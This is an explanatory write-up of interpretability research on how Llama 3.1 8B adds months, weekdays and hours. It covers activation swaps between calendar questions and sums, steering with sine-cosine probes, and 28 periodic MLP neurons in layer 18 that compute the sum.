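The success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points after the MLP in layer 18. This MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs into a result, both for calendar questions and for plain sums.

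A learned subspace can change a model's answer without showing how the model normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes edits that act through a normally dormant pathway. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied distributed alignment search with the cross-entropy objective, which Feucht and colleagues also used. At most of the locations they tested, the learned subspace changed the output more than copying the whole hidden state did, including some locations where copying the whole state had no significant effect. The restriction to flat subspaces also matters. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, one can match any network to any algorithm under reasonable assumptions.

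A simpler test on Llama supports the location. When Feucht and colleagues copied whole hidden states between prompts, the answer also appeared at the last token from about layer 18. Swapping hidden states between tasks gives further evidence, because the researchers had not trained any subspace to make such swaps work.

### Swapping months and sums

If Llama turns "six months after August" into 14, we should be able to move that 14 into a plain sum. To test this, Feucht and colleagues combined the answer subspaces for months and sums, then copied the part of the hidden state in this combined subspace from one kind of prompt to the other.

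Copying Llama's activations from "6 + 8 =" into a month question should produce February, because 14 wraps around to 2. Such swaps gave the predicted month about as often as Llama answers month questions correctly without them. For weekdays and hours, the swaps worked at least 40 percent of the time. In the month and weekday questions, Llama did not simply write the copied number.

In the opposite swap, copying from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum tended to make Llama answer 14. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 both have the answer September, but after the swap the model answered 9 in one case and 21 in the other. These two sums are the same point on a twelve-step circle, so that circle alone could not have produced the different answers.

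For questions that Llama got wrong, such as the one about twenty months after October, the swap still revealed the correct sum (here 10 + 20 = 30) in 63 percent of interventions. Many of the wrong answers must therefore arise after the addition, when the model converts the sum to a month.

Sometimes the answer was exactly 100 too high, for example 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama doesn't represent the hundreds in calendar questions because the sums are always small. Such errors are also consistent with circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, because numbers that differ by 100, such as 14 and 114, are at the same point on each circle.

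The results for weekdays were less clear. When the researchers counted Monday as 1, the sums that appeared after a swap were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5. Yet their later steering results best fit Saturday as 0. They could not explain either numbering, but the two may be compatible. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, and the weekday steering used only circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, on which 10 and 0 are the same point.

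Months and numbers share a code in other models too. Gould and colleagues trained a method to split a token's representation in Pythia-1.4B into its position in a sequence and the sequence it belongs to. When they combined the position of the Roman numeral III with the sequence of "January", the result decoded to March. This also worked for most other numerals up to XII, although the data used to train this split contained no Roman numerals.

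### Steering with probes trained on sums

The swaps show that calendar questions and sums share a format. To find out what that format is, Feucht and colleagues trained probes to predict the sine and cosine of the answer, using only prompts of the form "a + b =". When they applied these probes to the hidden states for months, weekdays and hours, the sums again lay on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10.

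They then used the probes to change the sum in the middle of a calendar question. For each period T, they replaced the sine and cosine of the old sum with those of a target n′:

new sine = α r sin(2πn′/T)

new cosine = α r cos(2πn′/T)

Here r is the radius of the circle in the original hidden state and α sets the strength of the edit. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Changing the sum to 6 moves the state from 252° to 216° on the circle of period 10 and from 180° to 0° on the circle of period 2, which should change the answer to June.

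On average across prompts, steering made the intended answer more probable in all four tasks. But the researchers had to set α to 10, which makes the circles ten times their natural size. Results also varied by prompt, with steering mostly working for seven months after January but largely failing for three. The interpretability company Goodfire's blog post about the work, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

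The experiment is good evidence that later layers respond to the angles on these circles, since damage alone would be unlikely to make the model favour the chosen month. It doesn't show that the circles at their normal size determine the answer by themselves. Some information about the original sum probably remains elsewhere in the hidden state, and the edit has to outweigh it.

### The 28 neurons in layer 18

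To find out which neurons compute the sum, Feucht and colleagues compared each neuron's output direction d with the answer subspace R:

score = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

The score is 1 if the neuron's output lies entirely in that subspace and 0 if none of it does. They chose a cut-off of 0.4 by eye, which left 28 neurons for addition, about 0.2 percent of the MLP neurons in layer 18. The same cut-off left 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these except one of the hours neurons were among the 28.

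The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with period 10, for example, has similar activations for sums of 4, 14 and 24. It writes mainly to the two directions that the period-10 probe had found independently.

The next table compares Llama's normal accuracy with its accuracy after two ablations. The first sets the 28 neurons to zero, and the second sets all other MLP neurons in layer 18 to zero. The month and weekday problems use intervals of at most one full cycle.

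| Task | Normal | Without the 28 | Only the 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |
| Sums | 95% | 24% | 86% |

Removing 28 neurons does far more damage than removing the thousands of others in the same MLP. Both tests leave the rest of the network intact, so the second doesn't show that the 28 neurons are enough for addition. These neurons also don't explain everything in layer 18. Most of the drop from 95 to 86 percent came from sums of two large numbers, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that their cut-off excluded some neurons with long periods.

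### Computing 18 + 4

For example, the groups work together to answer the question "what time will it be four hours after 18:00?" On each circle, the angles for 18 and 4 should add up to the angle for 22.

| Period | 18 | 4 | Sum of angles | Matching numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0, 2, 4, … 22 |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 504°, or 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22 |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 432°, or 72° | 2, 12, 22 |
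| 20 | 324° | 72° | 396°, or 36° | 2, 22 |

Each neuron pushes the hidden state in its own direction on the circle, by an amount that depends on the two inputs. When Feucht and colleagues added these pushes for each group, the totals pointed approximately to 22 on all four circles. The neurons with periods 50 and 100 were almost inactive for this question. The four circles in the table cannot distinguish 22 from 2, so something outside the 28 neurons, perhaps a rough estimate of size, must help choose between them.

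Each of Llama's neurons multiplies two factors, both weighted sums of the hidden state. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one factor depends mostly on the starting hour and the other on the number of hours to add. For example, in one neuron with period 5, the first factor responds to hours divisible by 5, such as 15:00, and the second to intervals that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, such as six or eleven hours. The product is therefore large for additions like 15 + 6, whose result also leaves a remainder of 1. Such products could supply the multiplication needed to add angles, a step still missing from the helix account of GPT-J. In plain addition, however, both factors depend on both numbers, so their roles are less clearly separated.

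A neuron like this one resembles the heuristic neurons of Nikankin and colleagues. But only six neurons have period 5, too few for each of the 25 pairs of remainders to have its own, so it is their combined output that matters. Feucht and colleagues held the interval fixed, changed the starting hour, and found that the combined output moved around the circle roughly as it should. This result is better evidence for a general procedure than labels for single neurons, although it does not cover every pair of inputs.

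The two neurons with period 2 respond to parity. One responds when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, the other when two even numbers give an even sum, and they push the hidden state in opposite directions. When Feucht and colleagues removed only these two neurons, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours. Under the Clock algorithm's cosine scores, 22 scores 2.93 points higher than 21 on the four circles in the table combined, but only 0.93 points higher without the period-2 circle. The parity neurons thus add a large margin between neighbouring numbers, which the longer circles separate least well.

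### What the circle of months does

Feucht and colleagues confirmed that Llama 3.1 8B has the circles that Engels and colleagues described. A circular probe found them across the layers at the month or weekday token. At the last token, where the addition takes place, the probe could not reliably read a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the sum had appeared in layer 18.

Editing the circle at the input can therefore change the answer even though Llama doesn't add by rotating it. If a researcher moves August to October's position, later layers receive 10 instead of 8 and add 6 to that, which gives April. Rotating the circle would also give April, so the edit shows that Llama gets the month from the circle but not how it adds.

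Even when a probe and an intervention both succeed, they may therefore identify a format that the model uses somewhere other than in the calculation being studied. Researchers have to look at the token and layer where the calculation happens, and choose a test in which the candidate formats would give different results. The swap from months into sums was such a test, because 9 and 21 are different numbers in base-10 addition but the same position on a circle of twelve months.

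Circular structure matters again after the addition. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) averaged the hidden states in layer 28 of the same model over all questions with the same answer. The averages for weekdays and for months formed closed loops. Moving the state along the weekday loop changed the most likely answer one day at a time, whereas moving it in a straight line between two days made probability jump between days that are not neighbours. The circle that Engels and colleagues saw in Mistral's later layers may likewise come after the calculation, but the Llama results alone don't show that Mistral adds in base 10.

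### From 14 to February

Researchers have not yet explained how Llama converts the sum to a month. Feucht and colleagues did not study this step, which takes place somewhere after layer 18. Llama cannot rely on the units digit alone, since 14 and 24 share a units digit but stand for February and December. Its accuracy fell from 100 percent for sums up to 12 to 68 percent for sums from 13 to 24 and 31 percent for sums from 25 to 36. If Llama subtracted 12 by turning a circle, larger sums would not obviously be harder. They might be harder if it relied on separately learned associations and large sums of months were rare in the training text, but no experiment has tested this.

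The calendar sums were also small, at most 36 for months, 21 for weekdays and 71 for hours, and even the plain sums did not exceed 200. All the questions involved counting forwards. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions such as which month is four months before July, or how many months lie between July and September, so it is unclear whether the same 28 neurons are involved in those.
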